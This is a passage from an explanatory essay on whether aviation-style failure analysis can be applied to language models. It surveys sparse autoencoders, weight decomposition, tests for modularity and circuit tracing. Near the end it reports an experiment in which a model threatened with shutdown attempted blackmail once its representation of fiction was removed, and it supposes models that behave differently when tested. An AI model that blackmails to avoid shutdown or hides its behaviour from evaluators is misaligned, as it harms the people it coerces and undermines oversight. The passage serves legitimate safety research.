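Now suppose that the first neuron fails and outputs zero. Each direction keeps only its second coordinate:

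| Active feature | Its direction | Squared length left | Output after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | Nothing |
| 2 | (0.31, 0.95) | 0.90 | Feature 2 at 0.60, feature 3 falsely at 0.25 |
| 3 | (−0.81, 0.59) | 0.35 | Feature 3 at 0.04, feature 2 falsely at 0.25 |
| 4 | (−0.81, −0.59) | 0.35 | Feature 4 at 0.04, feature 5 falsely at 0.25 |
| 5 | (0.31, −0.95) | 0.90 | Feature 5 at 0.60, feature 4 falsely at 0.25 |

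One failed neuron damages all five functions. Feature 1 disappears, and the network misidentifies feature 3 as feature 2 and feature 4 as feature 5. By contrast, the failure of one hydraulic pump did not affect the other two systems.

In a realistic layer, the damage is spread more thinly. Deleting one of 4,096 neurons removes on average 1/4,096 of a direction's squared length, and two random directions overlap by only about 0.016. Losing one neuron may therefore barely matter, but the analyst can't describe the loss in a usable FMEA row because it consists of thousands of tiny effects on functions she hasn't listed.

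The toy networks also produced a somewhat encouraging result. Their features often formed small groups, such as opposite pairs or pentagons, with each group at right angles to the others, so features interfered only within their own group. These groups resemble Simon's rooms. However, Elhage and colleagues suspect that this geometry is partly specific to their toy model.

### Searching for features with sparse autoencoders

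If a layer packs in many features and uses only a few at a time, it may be possible to work backwards from the activations to the features. Researchers attempt this with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that they train on a large collection of activations from one place in the model. It has two steps:

features = σ(encoder weights × activations + bias)

reconstruction = decoder weights × features + bias

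The function σ sets most feature values to zero. One popular version, TopK, keeps only the k largest. There are usually many more features than neurons. Each feature has its own direction in the decoder, and these directions form a dictionary. Training makes the reconstruction close to the original activations while keeping the number of active features small, either with a penalty or a fixed k. In the pentagon example, a dictionary with five entries could in principle recover all five directions from two neurons, because usually only one feature is active.

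These dictionaries come closer to a parts list than anything built from neurons. Many entries have a short description that fits the texts on which they are active, and researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say that a proper list would be unique, complete and made of units that do not divide further. Engineers would want the same from the parts column of an FMEA, although they can work with divisible parts such as pumps if everyone divides them the same way.

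### Running the search again with another seed

Training a dictionary starts from random values determined by a number called the seed. If the features existed in the network independently of the dictionary, changing the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained two dictionaries of about 32,000 features on one layer, using the same data in the same order but different seeds. An algorithm paired the features one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one.

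Only 42 per cent of the features met this standard. Across nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the features in one dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight. In Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, two dictionaries of 131,000 features each had only 30 per cent in common. Many unshared features had good descriptions, so an analyst who ran the search once would have no obvious warning that a different run would have listed different features.

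However, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its training runs were robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose suggest that such results depend on smaller dictionaries and an older design, which uses a ReLU with a sparsity penalty instead of TopK. They found more overlap between seeds with that design.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the starting values. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. About 52 per cent of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs, while 10 per cent were unstable and reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The older ReLU design had 81 per cent stable features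 at its best, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately. Longer training helped only up to a point, as about 8 per cent of features were unstable even after 10 billion tokens.

The unstable features mattered less for the model's ordinary performance. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often, and the model's predictions still suffered much less. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to explain typical behaviour, but it is weaker evidence for a safety analyst, because average performance barely reflects a function that the model needs once in a million inputs, and the unstable features were active on only 0.18 per cent of tokens.

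They also found that the unstable features occupy much the same region of activation space in every run, even though the individual directions differ. In Simon's terms, the room is the same in each run but the partitions are in different places. The researchers showed how this can happen with an artificial test in which they placed 20 known features in a shared two-dimensional plane. Different runs recovered the plane but gave different directions within it. This suggests that a region may be a more reproducible unit than a feature, though it does not prove that every unstable feature in a real model has the same cause.

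A good description of a feature doesn't show that the feature would reappear in a repeat run. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The share of features that recurred across runs collapsed, but many of the features' descriptions still scored highly on automatic tests.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

The researcher also has to choose how many features the dictionary will have. Leask and colleagues compared eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Google's Gemma 2 2B. They inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction quality. If it improved, the new feature carried information the smaller dictionary had missed. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already contained that information, and the combined dictionary included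 it twice.

The researchers found that larger dictionaries contained new features, so the smaller ones were incomplete, but also new versions of old features. A broad feature sometimes split into narrower ones. More surprisingly, some features in the larger dictionary combined several from the smaller one. The researchers explain these combined features with an example of coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have three entries for colours and three for shapes, and would need two active entries to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary might have nine entries, one for each combination, and need only one. Training favours the larger dictionary because it uses fewer features at a time, even though it adds no information.

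To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of an existing one. It broke down a feature for Einstein into features that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". An FMEA of the larger dictionary would have one row for the failure of the Einstein feature, while an FMEA of a smaller one might spread that failure over three rows. This need not rule out an FMEA, since an engineer can also analyse a pump whole or piece by piece. But the pump's drawing shows which pieces belong to it, whereas the size of the dictionary is a matter of judgement. Leask and colleagues advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

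### What the dictionary leaves out

No dictionary reconstructs the activations perfectly. In the main setting of Gerasimov and colleagues, the reconstruction missed about 11 per cent of the variation. The effect on the model can be larger than one would expect from that figure. Bushnaq and colleagues report that when earlier researchers replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with the reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million features, the model performed only as well as it had after a tenth of its original training.

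A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error may level off above zero as its dictionary grows. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) starts from evidence of this plateau and, using Google's Gemma 9B, divides the remaining error into features missing from the dictionary, error that a linear function of the activations can predict, and nonlinear error. A large part was linearly predictable. The remaining error is therefore not just random noise, and an analyst has no grounds for assuming that it contains nothing relevant to safety.

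Training a dictionary on a single subject helps to some extent. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that dictionaries trained only on clinical text left a smaller error than general-purpose dictionaries for the same model, but a larger share of that error was nonlinear. A developer who needs a safety claim about a medical assistant might therefore get a fuller list of the model's parts in that setting, though what is still missing would be harder to express as directions.

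### Components of the weights

Even a perfect dictionary would describe what a layer represents but not how the network computes it. The computation depends on the weights, which developers change when they fine-tune a model. Parameter decomposition therefore looks for the parts in the weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) treats all of a network's weights as one vector and divides it into components that add up to the original. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation the method requires, and *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended it to small transformers.

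The latest version, by Bushnaq and colleagues, breaks each weight matrix into a sum of very simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far its input points along one direction, v, and adds a proportional amount of another direction, u, to the output. The matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition. A separate network estimates which pieces matter for each token. Training pushes down the number of pieces estimated to matter, while requiring the model's output to stay nearly the same when the others are switched off, fully or partly, in any combination.

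This requirement is unusually close to what a safety engineer wants because it covers combinations of failures. Bushnaq and colleagues can't test every combination, so they test random ones and also search automatically for the most damaging ones. The requirement makes the method less likely to produce narrow parts for particular inputs, since parts that are supposed to be off may be switched on during training.

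The researchers decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They allowed the method up to 38,912 weight components, of which it used 9,972, with an average of 205 mattering for any one token. When they varied the limit from half to four times the main setting, the number of components in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. The dictionaries of transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation and are related to sparse autoencoders, grew almost as fast as the limit allowed. The choice of size therefore matters much less for weight components than for transcoders.

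The components still fail the other tests. The model performs almost as well as the original with all of them switched on, but with only those judged important, it performs about as well as the original did after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. The search for harmful combinations also succeeds if it runs for long enough. Switching off supposedly unimportant components changed the predictions by 0.83 after 20 steps of the search and by 40 after 320 steps, on a scale where zero means no change. Some components that an analyst would mark as irrelevant to an input can therefore ruin the output if certain combinations of them fail together. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete protection against such searches may be neither necessary nor desirable, because an adversary can exploit combinations that would hardly ever occur by chance. A safety case would have to show that harmful combinations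 are that rare among the failures and changes it covers.

The list of components also depends on the random seed, even when the number of components is stable. When Bushnaq and colleagues compared runs with different seeds, a component's closest match had an average cosine similarity of only 0.28. This comparison is strict because a component must match in both its input and output directions, but even when compared separately, those directions scored only about 0.5. The directions of transcoders trained in the usual way scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The researchers doubt that there is a single correct decomposition and suggest that many equally faithful ones may exist.

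Scale is another obstacle. The decomposed model is about 120 times smaller than Llama 3 8B, and the decomposition left out the table that turns tokens into vectors, which holds more than half of the model's weights. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the computation by looking only for the components that handle a chosen set of inputs. That could suit an analyst studying one behaviour, but it would not list the network's other parts.

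### The parts column today

An FMEA needs a stable and complete parts list, which analysts don't currently have for large language models. An analyst can list every neuron and attention head but can't assign each a function. Sparse autoencoders produce parts that are easier to describe, but the list changes with the random seed and dictionary size and leaves part of the network's activity unexplained. Parameter decomposition may work better for questions about retraining because it works on the weights, but so far it has been shown only on small models.

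The analyst can still use a dictionary as a working convention if she records how she made it, repeats the search with other seeds and gives the unexplained error its own row. She would have to make pessimistic assumptions about what that error might do, as the FAA lets analysts do for a microchip. Larger parts might also work better. The regions that reappear across seeds suggest that a group of features could be reproducible even when the individual features are not.

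## Testing whether a network divides into modules

A module is a part of a network, larger than a single feature, that someone can disable or change with little effect on the functions assigned to other parts. An analyst could give a module its own row in an FMEA, because disabling it would predictably impair little besides its own function. Analysts have to test experimentally whether a network has modules, and the best experiment comes from the study of brain damage.

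### Double dissociation

Neurologists have described a patient who could recognise faces normally but not objects, and other patients who had lost the ability to recognise faces. Losing face recognition doesn't by itself show that the brain handles faces separately, because faces might just be harder to recognise than objects, in which case almost any damage would affect them first. The patient with the opposite problem rules this out. Researchers call this pattern a double dissociation, in which disabling part A harms function A but spares function B, and disabling part B does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, describe it as neuroscience's gold standard for showing that two functions depend on separable machinery.

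They also give an index that turns the result into one number:

index = smaller intended drop in accuracy − larger unintended drop

If the result is negative, the index is zero. Suppose an analyst assigns part A of a language model to medical questions and part B to legal questions. The table shows four invented results, with the drops in percentage points:

| Result | Medical drop, A disabled | Legal drop, A disabled | Medical drop, B disabled | Legal drop, B disabled | Index |
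|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40 | 2 | 3 | 35 | 0.32 |
| One-sided | 40 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.01 |
| Large side effects | 40 | 30 | 25 | 35 | 0.05 |
| Little effect | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |

Only the strong result supports treating A and B as modules. In the one-sided case, legal questions don't depend much on part B. If there is little effect, either the two parts do nothing important or other parts of the model can replace them.

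The index alone can obscure the size of the side effects, which is what a safety analyst most needs to know. Intended drops of 90 points with a side effect of 58 would also give an index of 0.32, but disabling either part would badly damage the other function. The analyst should therefore report the largest side effect separately, because it bounds how much a failure in one part can damage the other function.

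Many studies instead measure selectivity, which is how much more strongly a unit responds to one kind of input than to another. This is weaker evidence because a unit can respond selectively without being needed for the task. For example, the pressure gauge on an aircraft's hydraulic system responds only to that system's pressure, but the system would still steer the aircraft if the gauge were disconnected.

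### Groups in the weight graph

Some early work looked for modules using only the weights, without testing functions. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues treated a network as a graph in which each neuron is a point and each weight is a link whose strength is the weight's absolute value. They then used an algorithm designed to find groups of neurons with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups. This is similar to how Simon found rooms in his table of heat flows.

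They scored each grouping with a measure called the normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = sum over all groups of (link strength leaving the group ÷ total link strength at the group's neurons)

The total counts each link inside the group twice, once at each end. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's link strength that leaves the group. In the small version of Simon's building, each room has a leak of 0.01 and a total of 2.01, so the share is about 0.5 per cent.

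Filan and colleagues first tested networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained to classify small pictures of digits or clothing. After this training, they gradually removed, or pruned, 90 per cent of the weights while training the networks further. They compared each network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. In one set of ten digit networks, they divided each network's neurons into ten groups. On average, about 67 per cent of a group's link strength went to neurons in other groups, compared with about 74 per cent in the shuffled copies. All ten networks were more clustered than every one of 320 shuffled copies.

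Training had clearly produced some grouping, but the groups were still heavily connected to each other. The precursor to this study, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), calls the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

Larger networks gave mixed results. Six published classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were all more clustered than their shuffled copies. Medium-sized networks trained on a smaller collection usually were not, unless the researchers had both pruned them and trained them with dropout, which switches off random units.

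Filan and colleagues suspected that groups form when different neurons compute different things. To test this, they trained networks on pairs of digits placed side by side. Some networks saw two copies of the same digit and had to name it. Others saw two different digits and had to give the last digit of their sum, so it would help to process the two halves separately. The networks that added were more clustered than the others relative to their shuffled copies, but not in absolute terms, which modestly supports the idea. The researchers did not disable any of the groups to see which functions suffered, so an analyst could use the groups only as candidates for subsystem boundaries.

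### Masks for separate skills

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, started from functions instead. They took a trained network, froze its weights and searched for the ones it needed for one chosen skill. The search learned an on-off switch for each weight, and together these switches formed a mask. A penalty pushed the switches towards off, so only those the skill needed should have stayed on. They could then invert the mask, removing the weights the skill had needed, and see what the rest of the network could still do.

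In one experiment a network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. Each sum had its own input and output units. The researchers tested an ordinary feedforward network and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, which feeds its activations back into itself at each time step. Both were completely accurate before the researchers removed any weights.

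| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Those for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Those for c + d | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM | Those for a + b | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | Those for c + d | 99% | 2% |

This is a strong double dissociation, with an index of 0.71 for the feedforward network and 0.97 for the LSTM. The dissociation is hard to dismiss as a product of the search, because nobody had tuned the remaining weights to perform the other sum.

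However, the experiment made separation easy by giving each sum its own inputs and outputs. When Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply using the same input and output units, the masks for the two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the middle. They thought the separation might still be too weak to prevent the operations from interfering with each other. Across these experiments, sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on how similar the operations were.

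The network in the double addition experiment learned the same operation twice, in two nearly separate sets of weights. This separation can keep a failure in one copy from spreading to the other, as it can in hydraulic systems, but it also has a drawback for safety. If a developer corrects an error in one copy, the other may keep making it, so she would need to know that the second copy exists.

### Modules spread across neurons

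If two functions share every neuron, an analyst cannot separate them by choosing which neurons to disable. They may still be separable as subspaces, which are sets of directions in the space of activations. Saha and colleagues distinguish three levels of modularity according to what it takes to separate two functions. In each case they multiply the vector of activations, h, by a matrix Q:

z = Qh

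They then divide z into three blocks, with one for function A, one for function B and a residual for everything else. At the unit level, Q can only reorder the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons. At the orthogonal level, Q can also rotate the space. At the linear level, Q can be any invertible matrix that doesn't stretch the space too unevenly, so the directions for the two functions don't have to be at right angles.

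A layer with two neurons shows what the linear level adds. Suppose function A uses a quantity a, stored along the direction (1, 0), and function B uses a quantity b, stored along (0.71, 0.71). The first neuron's activation is then a + 0.71b, and the second neuron's is 0.71b. Setting the first neuron to zero removes a but also damages b. No rotation can solve this, because the directions are 45 degrees apart and rotations preserve angles. A linear map can recover both quantities exactly:

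a = first activation − second activation

b = second activation ÷ 0.71

The analyst can now set a to zero and convert back with the inverse of Q. The result is b × (0.71, 0.71), so b is intact.

Saha and colleagues find Q in a real network by training Q so that block A contains enough information for task A and block B enough for task B. They then run the network on new trials. At every time step they apply Q, set one block to zero, convert back and let the network continue. A double dissociation in the resulting accuracies counts as evidence of modules.

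### Results in recurrent networks

Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks of 256 units on 11 simple tasks from cognitive neuroscience. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another, which has no computation in common with the first, was to report the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used the softplus activation function, a smooth version of the rule that replaces negative sums with zero. Others used tanh, which squeezes every sum to between −1 and 1.

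| Network | Index for neurons | Index after a rotation | Index after a general linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

The softplus networks had modules made of ordinary neurons. The tanh networks had no such modules, even though 30 per cent of their neurons looked specialised, meaning their activity varied more than three times as much during one task as during the other. Disabling the neurons that most preferred one task damaged the other task so much that the index was zero, so using selectivity to identify modules would have given the wrong boundaries. A search for better sets of neurons raised the index to only 0.08, but a rotation revealed a clear double dissociation.

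The figures for linear maps are the best results across all the subspace sizes and stretching limits the researchers tried, so they may somewhat overstate how well linear maps perform.

The appendix reports a second experiment and gives the accuracies used to calculate the index. The networks received noisy evidence about both motion and colour, along with a signal indicating which one to report.

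| Part disabled | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the larger side effect is 3.6 points, so the index is about 0.28. This is a better result than it seems, because the index could hardly exceed 0.37 on this task. Each question has two possible answers, so a network that only guessed would still be right half the time. Because this limit depends on the task, index values from different tasks are not directly comparable.

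The residual would worry a safety engineer more, because disabling it lowers performance on both functions by about 15 points. It resembles a power supply that two subsystems share. An analysis of only the motion and colour subspaces would miss this common cause of failure.

A flexible enough map might create a separation that the network does not have. Saha and colleagues checked for this in the motion and colour networks. Maps trained on the true answers had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers and 0.0009 for maps with the same amount of stretching but random directions. The separation therefore reflects something about the trained network.

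The method also failed to separate tasks that share most of their computation, as it should. The tasks in each of two pairs required the same comparison of two stimuli, but one task in the first pair added a delay, and one in the second required the network to ignore some of its input. The index never exceeded 0.052 for either pair, even with the best linear map. This result is discouraging for some safety uses. Finding security flaws to fix them probably shares most of its computation with finding them to exploit them, so there may be no module that a developer could disable to remove only the harmful use.

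### Vision and language models

The evidence from vision and language models is weaker. Saha and colleagues looked for separate subspaces for the content and style of an image, and for the syntax and meaning of a sentence. They used retrieval, finding an image's or sentence's nearest neighbours within each subspace. They write in their abstract that these pairs "dissociate under subspace ablation", but they ablated subspaces only in the recurrent networks.

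In the image test, every picture had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style. In Swin-Base, a transformer for images, neighbours in the style subspace shared the picture's style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content subspace did. The corresponding ratio for content was 5.3. When Q could only reorder neurons, both ratios were close to 1, which means the subspaces did not separate style from content. Most of the other image models followed this pattern, but the ResNet family did not. The language models, GPT-2 XL and two smaller Pythia models, also showed much better separation after a rotation or linear map than with sets of neurons.

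The appendices report further checks on these models. Scrambling the content and style labels removed nearly all the separation. The method also failed to separate an image's content from its digit's category, which is the correct result because the exact content determines the digit. These checks support the claim that the information is arranged in separate subspaces. The appendices include no test that disables a subspace and measures what the model can no longer do. Saha and colleagues name such a behavioural test, for example removing the content subspace and checking object recognition, as a natural next step.

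This step matters because a subspace can contain information about a function even if the network barely uses that information or also has it elsewhere. In their motion and colour networks, an older method found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion evidence and another for colour. Both directions predicted the evidence well, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The retrieval results therefore do not yet justify assigning syntax and meaning to separate rows of an FMEA.

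### Splitting a classifier into components

*On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different test, for networks that sort inputs into classes. The test splits the network into one component per class, combines the components' scores to choose an answer, and compares that answer with the original network's.

They concentrate on inputs near a decision boundary, where a small change would alter the network's answer. Two classifiers can agree on most ordinary examples and still differ badly near the boundaries. Lee and colleagues find these inputs by their margin, which is the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores. A decomposition passes if it meets three conditions:

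- It disagrees with the original on at most 10 per cent of the inputs with the smallest margins. These are the lowest 20 per cent of the test inputs.
- No two components have an overlap above 0.5, where overlap is the number of units in both components divided by the number in either.
- Each component leaves out at least 30 per cent of the original units.

The first condition alone would be easy to satisfy by using nearly the whole network for every component. One existing pruning method, which did almost exactly this, disagreed with the original on only 1 per cent of inputs near boundaries, but its components had an overlap of 0.99.

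Lee and colleagues' own method learns a mask for each component without changing the network's weights. It trains the masks partly on inputs generated close to the boundaries. They tried it on BERT-small, a small language model, and two image classifiers:

| Network and task | Disagreement near boundaries | Largest overlap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small, 14 encyclopaedia topics | 5.2% | 0.36 | Passes |
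| BERT-small, 4 news topics | 21.3% | 0.40 | Fails |
| ResNet-34, images | Above the limit | Within the limit | Fails |
| DeiT-small, images | Above the limit | Within the limit | Fails |

Lee and colleagues conclude that language models can be decomposed and that vision models are hard to decompose. This conclusion is too broad, since the same language model passed on one task and failed on the other. They suggest that the components' task may be harder when there are fewer classes, but acknowledge that the two language tasks also differ in other ways.

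A network can also pass the test without having separate modules. In the successful case, each component keeps half of the units. Two randomly chosen halves would have an overlap of about 0.33, so the pair with the largest observed overlap, 0.36, shares slightly more units than expected by chance. With 14 components, an average unit belongs to seven of them, and its failure could affect seven classes. The researchers did not disable one component's units and check the other classes, so they did not test for a double dissociation.

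The components are also less reliable individually than together. The worst one disagreed with the original network on 51 per cent of the boundary inputs for its class. The other components can make up for this when all the scores are combined, but that doesn't help an analyst examining the worst component alone.

Lee and colleagues say in their introduction that decomposition makes verification, the mathematical proof that a network has a stated property, significantly more scalable. This would be a major benefit, because the computation needed for a proof could depend on the size of a component instead of the whole network. But they report no measurements of the gain, and their conclusion leaves the link with verification to future work.

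### Functions that nobody has named

All the tests of function require the analyst to choose in advance what to look for. Csordás and colleagues chose the skills, Saha and colleagues chose the pairs of tasks, and Lee and colleagues used the classifier's own list of classes. Filan and colleagues found groups without such a list, but their grouping does not show what each group does.

An engineer dividing an aircraft into subsystems also starts with a list of functions, but she can use the drawings to find parts that the list doesn't explain. A network's residual subspace shows only that the listed functions don't account for everything. If a language model learned to behave differently when it detected a test, and nobody thought to look for this, the behaviour could be in the residual subspace or in one labelled with another function. A double dissociation between medical and legal questions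 would not reveal it.

Saha and colleagues separate two functions at a time and leave larger divisions as an open question. Larger divisions need many more tests, because the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of functions, and one function's subspace may be separate from a second's but still overlap with a third's. An analyst can use an aircraft's layout to see which pairs need only a brief check, but she has no such guide for a network.

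### Influence between orthogonal directions

Even when a layer stores two quantities in orthogonal directions, altering one can affect the other, because later computations can combine them.

Suppose a layer stores x and y in separate neurons, and a unit in the next layer adds them, subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with zero. When x and y are both 0.8, the unit outputs 0.6, and raising y by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1. If an analyst sets x to zero and leaves y at 0.8, the output falls to zero, and raising y by 0.1 no longer changes it.

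In the motion and colour networks, the best single directions for predicting motion and colour were almost exactly at right angles, yet removing either had almost no effect. Orthogonal subspaces of 2 to 50 dimensions also gave an index close to zero. The functions separated only when Saha and colleagues allowed directions that were not at right angles. An analyst therefore cannot infer from right angles that two parts are independent. She has to alter one part and measure the other's function, using changes as large as those her safety claim covers.

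## Tracing connections and disabling one part at a time

An analyst can alter one part of a network and measure another to find out which parts are connected and what happens when one of them fails. For an aircraft, she does these jobs separately, first listing the interfaces from the drawings and then working through the failures. A network has no such drawings, so she needs experiments for both jobs, and a mistake in one is likely to carry over into the other.

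### A channel open to every layer

The residual stream lets any layer of a transformer read what any earlier layer wrote, unless a layer in between has cancelled it. The design doesn't determine which layers will read a given piece of information, so the analyst has to work this out from the weights or from experiments.

An analyst who uses only the weights finds too many connections. A feature adds one direction to the residual stream, and a later feature responds to another direction. The dot product of these directions measures how strongly the first feature can affect the second. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Tracing* that millions of features share the residual stream, so all of them are connected to some degree. When they listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features had no clear link to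 games.

Many of these connections never matter because the features they link are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues filter them out by weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together in a large sample of text. This makes the list much easier to interpret but is risky for a safety analyst. The filter would delete the link between the water pipe and the electrical junction box below it, because the pipe never leaked during the sample. If one feature always keeps another switched off, the two are never active together, so the filter can also delete their connection even though it matters constantly.

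### What the shared channel carries

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for information that many parts of a model use through this channel. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, gives one direction at each layer for every token in the model's vocabulary. They found each direction by calculating how a small change in the residual stream would affect the token's score, at that point in the text or later, and averaging the result over 1,000 prompts. Typically no more than about 25 of the directions are meaningfully active at once, and together they account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the activations.

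The researchers then altered these directions to see what depended on them. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" was active, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 prompts that needed a hidden step like this, swapping directions produced the matching new answer 70 per cent of the time.

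Information outside these directions had less effect. In a second experiment, the researchers took a fuller representation of the hidden step and split it into the part the lens could express and the remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer on 61 per cent of 90 prompts, though it held only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when the researchers held the first part at its original values. Most of the remainder's influence had therefore passed through the first part.

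One direction can also serve many functions. Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question, swaps like this worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. An analyst would have to treat such a direction as an interface shared by many functions, and this experiment covered only the ones the researchers thought to test.

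Some functions get the same information by another route. As the model read a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its internal representations. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. So blocking these directions would not stop every function that depends on the language.

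The experiment most relevant to safety used a scenario in which an AI assistant could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", which had been active while the model read the scenario, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. An analyst listing what keeps the model from blackmail might not think to include its representation of fiction. The model still declined in the other 167 runs, so this representation was only one of the causes.

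Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found separate modules around the shared channel. They also warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the channel, and their lens only covers concepts that fit in a single token. An analyst can use the lens to read some of what passes through one heavily used interface, but not to list every interface.

### Tracing one answer

Ameisen and colleagues developed a more detailed method, called circuit tracing, which maps the connections behind a single output. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others. The method has five steps.

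1. Researchers train a transcoder whose features imitate the model's MLP layers, the layers made of ordinary neurons. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. Putting these features in place of the MLP layers gives a replacement model.
2. They adjust the replacement model for one prompt. They measure how far each imitated layer is from the original and add the difference back as an error term. They also copy the original attention patterns and normalisation factors and hold them fixed. On that prompt, the adjusted version gives exactly the same output as the original.
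3. They draw a graph whose points are the input tokens, active features, error terms and possible outputs. The strength of each link is the source's activation multiplied by a weight.
4. They remove the points and links with the least influence on the output. The standard settings remove about nine-tenths of the points and lose about 20 per cent of the explanation. They then group related features by hand.
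5. They test the graph's predictions by suppressing or boosting features in the original model.

The error terms are essential because the replacement model only roughly imitates the original. Without them, the best replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only 50 per cent of test prompts, although the researchers had left out the easiest ones.

The following invented example shows the inputs to a feature that makes a model say "Austin":

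| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| The word "Dallas" | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Error term | | | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 4.0 |

According to the graph, removing the "Texas" feature would halve the total. An eighth of the total comes from the error term, and the analyst can't trace this further back because error terms have no incoming links.

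Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a real case of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin. When they suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features became weaker, but the neighbouring features for saying a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". These results are good evidence for the path through Texas.

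The graphs are less reliable across many layers. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between a graph's prediction of one feature's influence on another and the measured effect of removing the first feature. But after a disturbance, the adjusted replacement matched the original model fairly well one layer later and less and less well in later layers. This is a serious weakness for an analyst trying to set a limit on a failure's effects, because the residual stream can carry those effects to the last layer.

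### What an attribution graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and they say that even in these cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Holding the attention patterns fixed causes some of the failures. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of features active on option B, but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. The model did that mainly through its attention patterns, which the graph takes as given.

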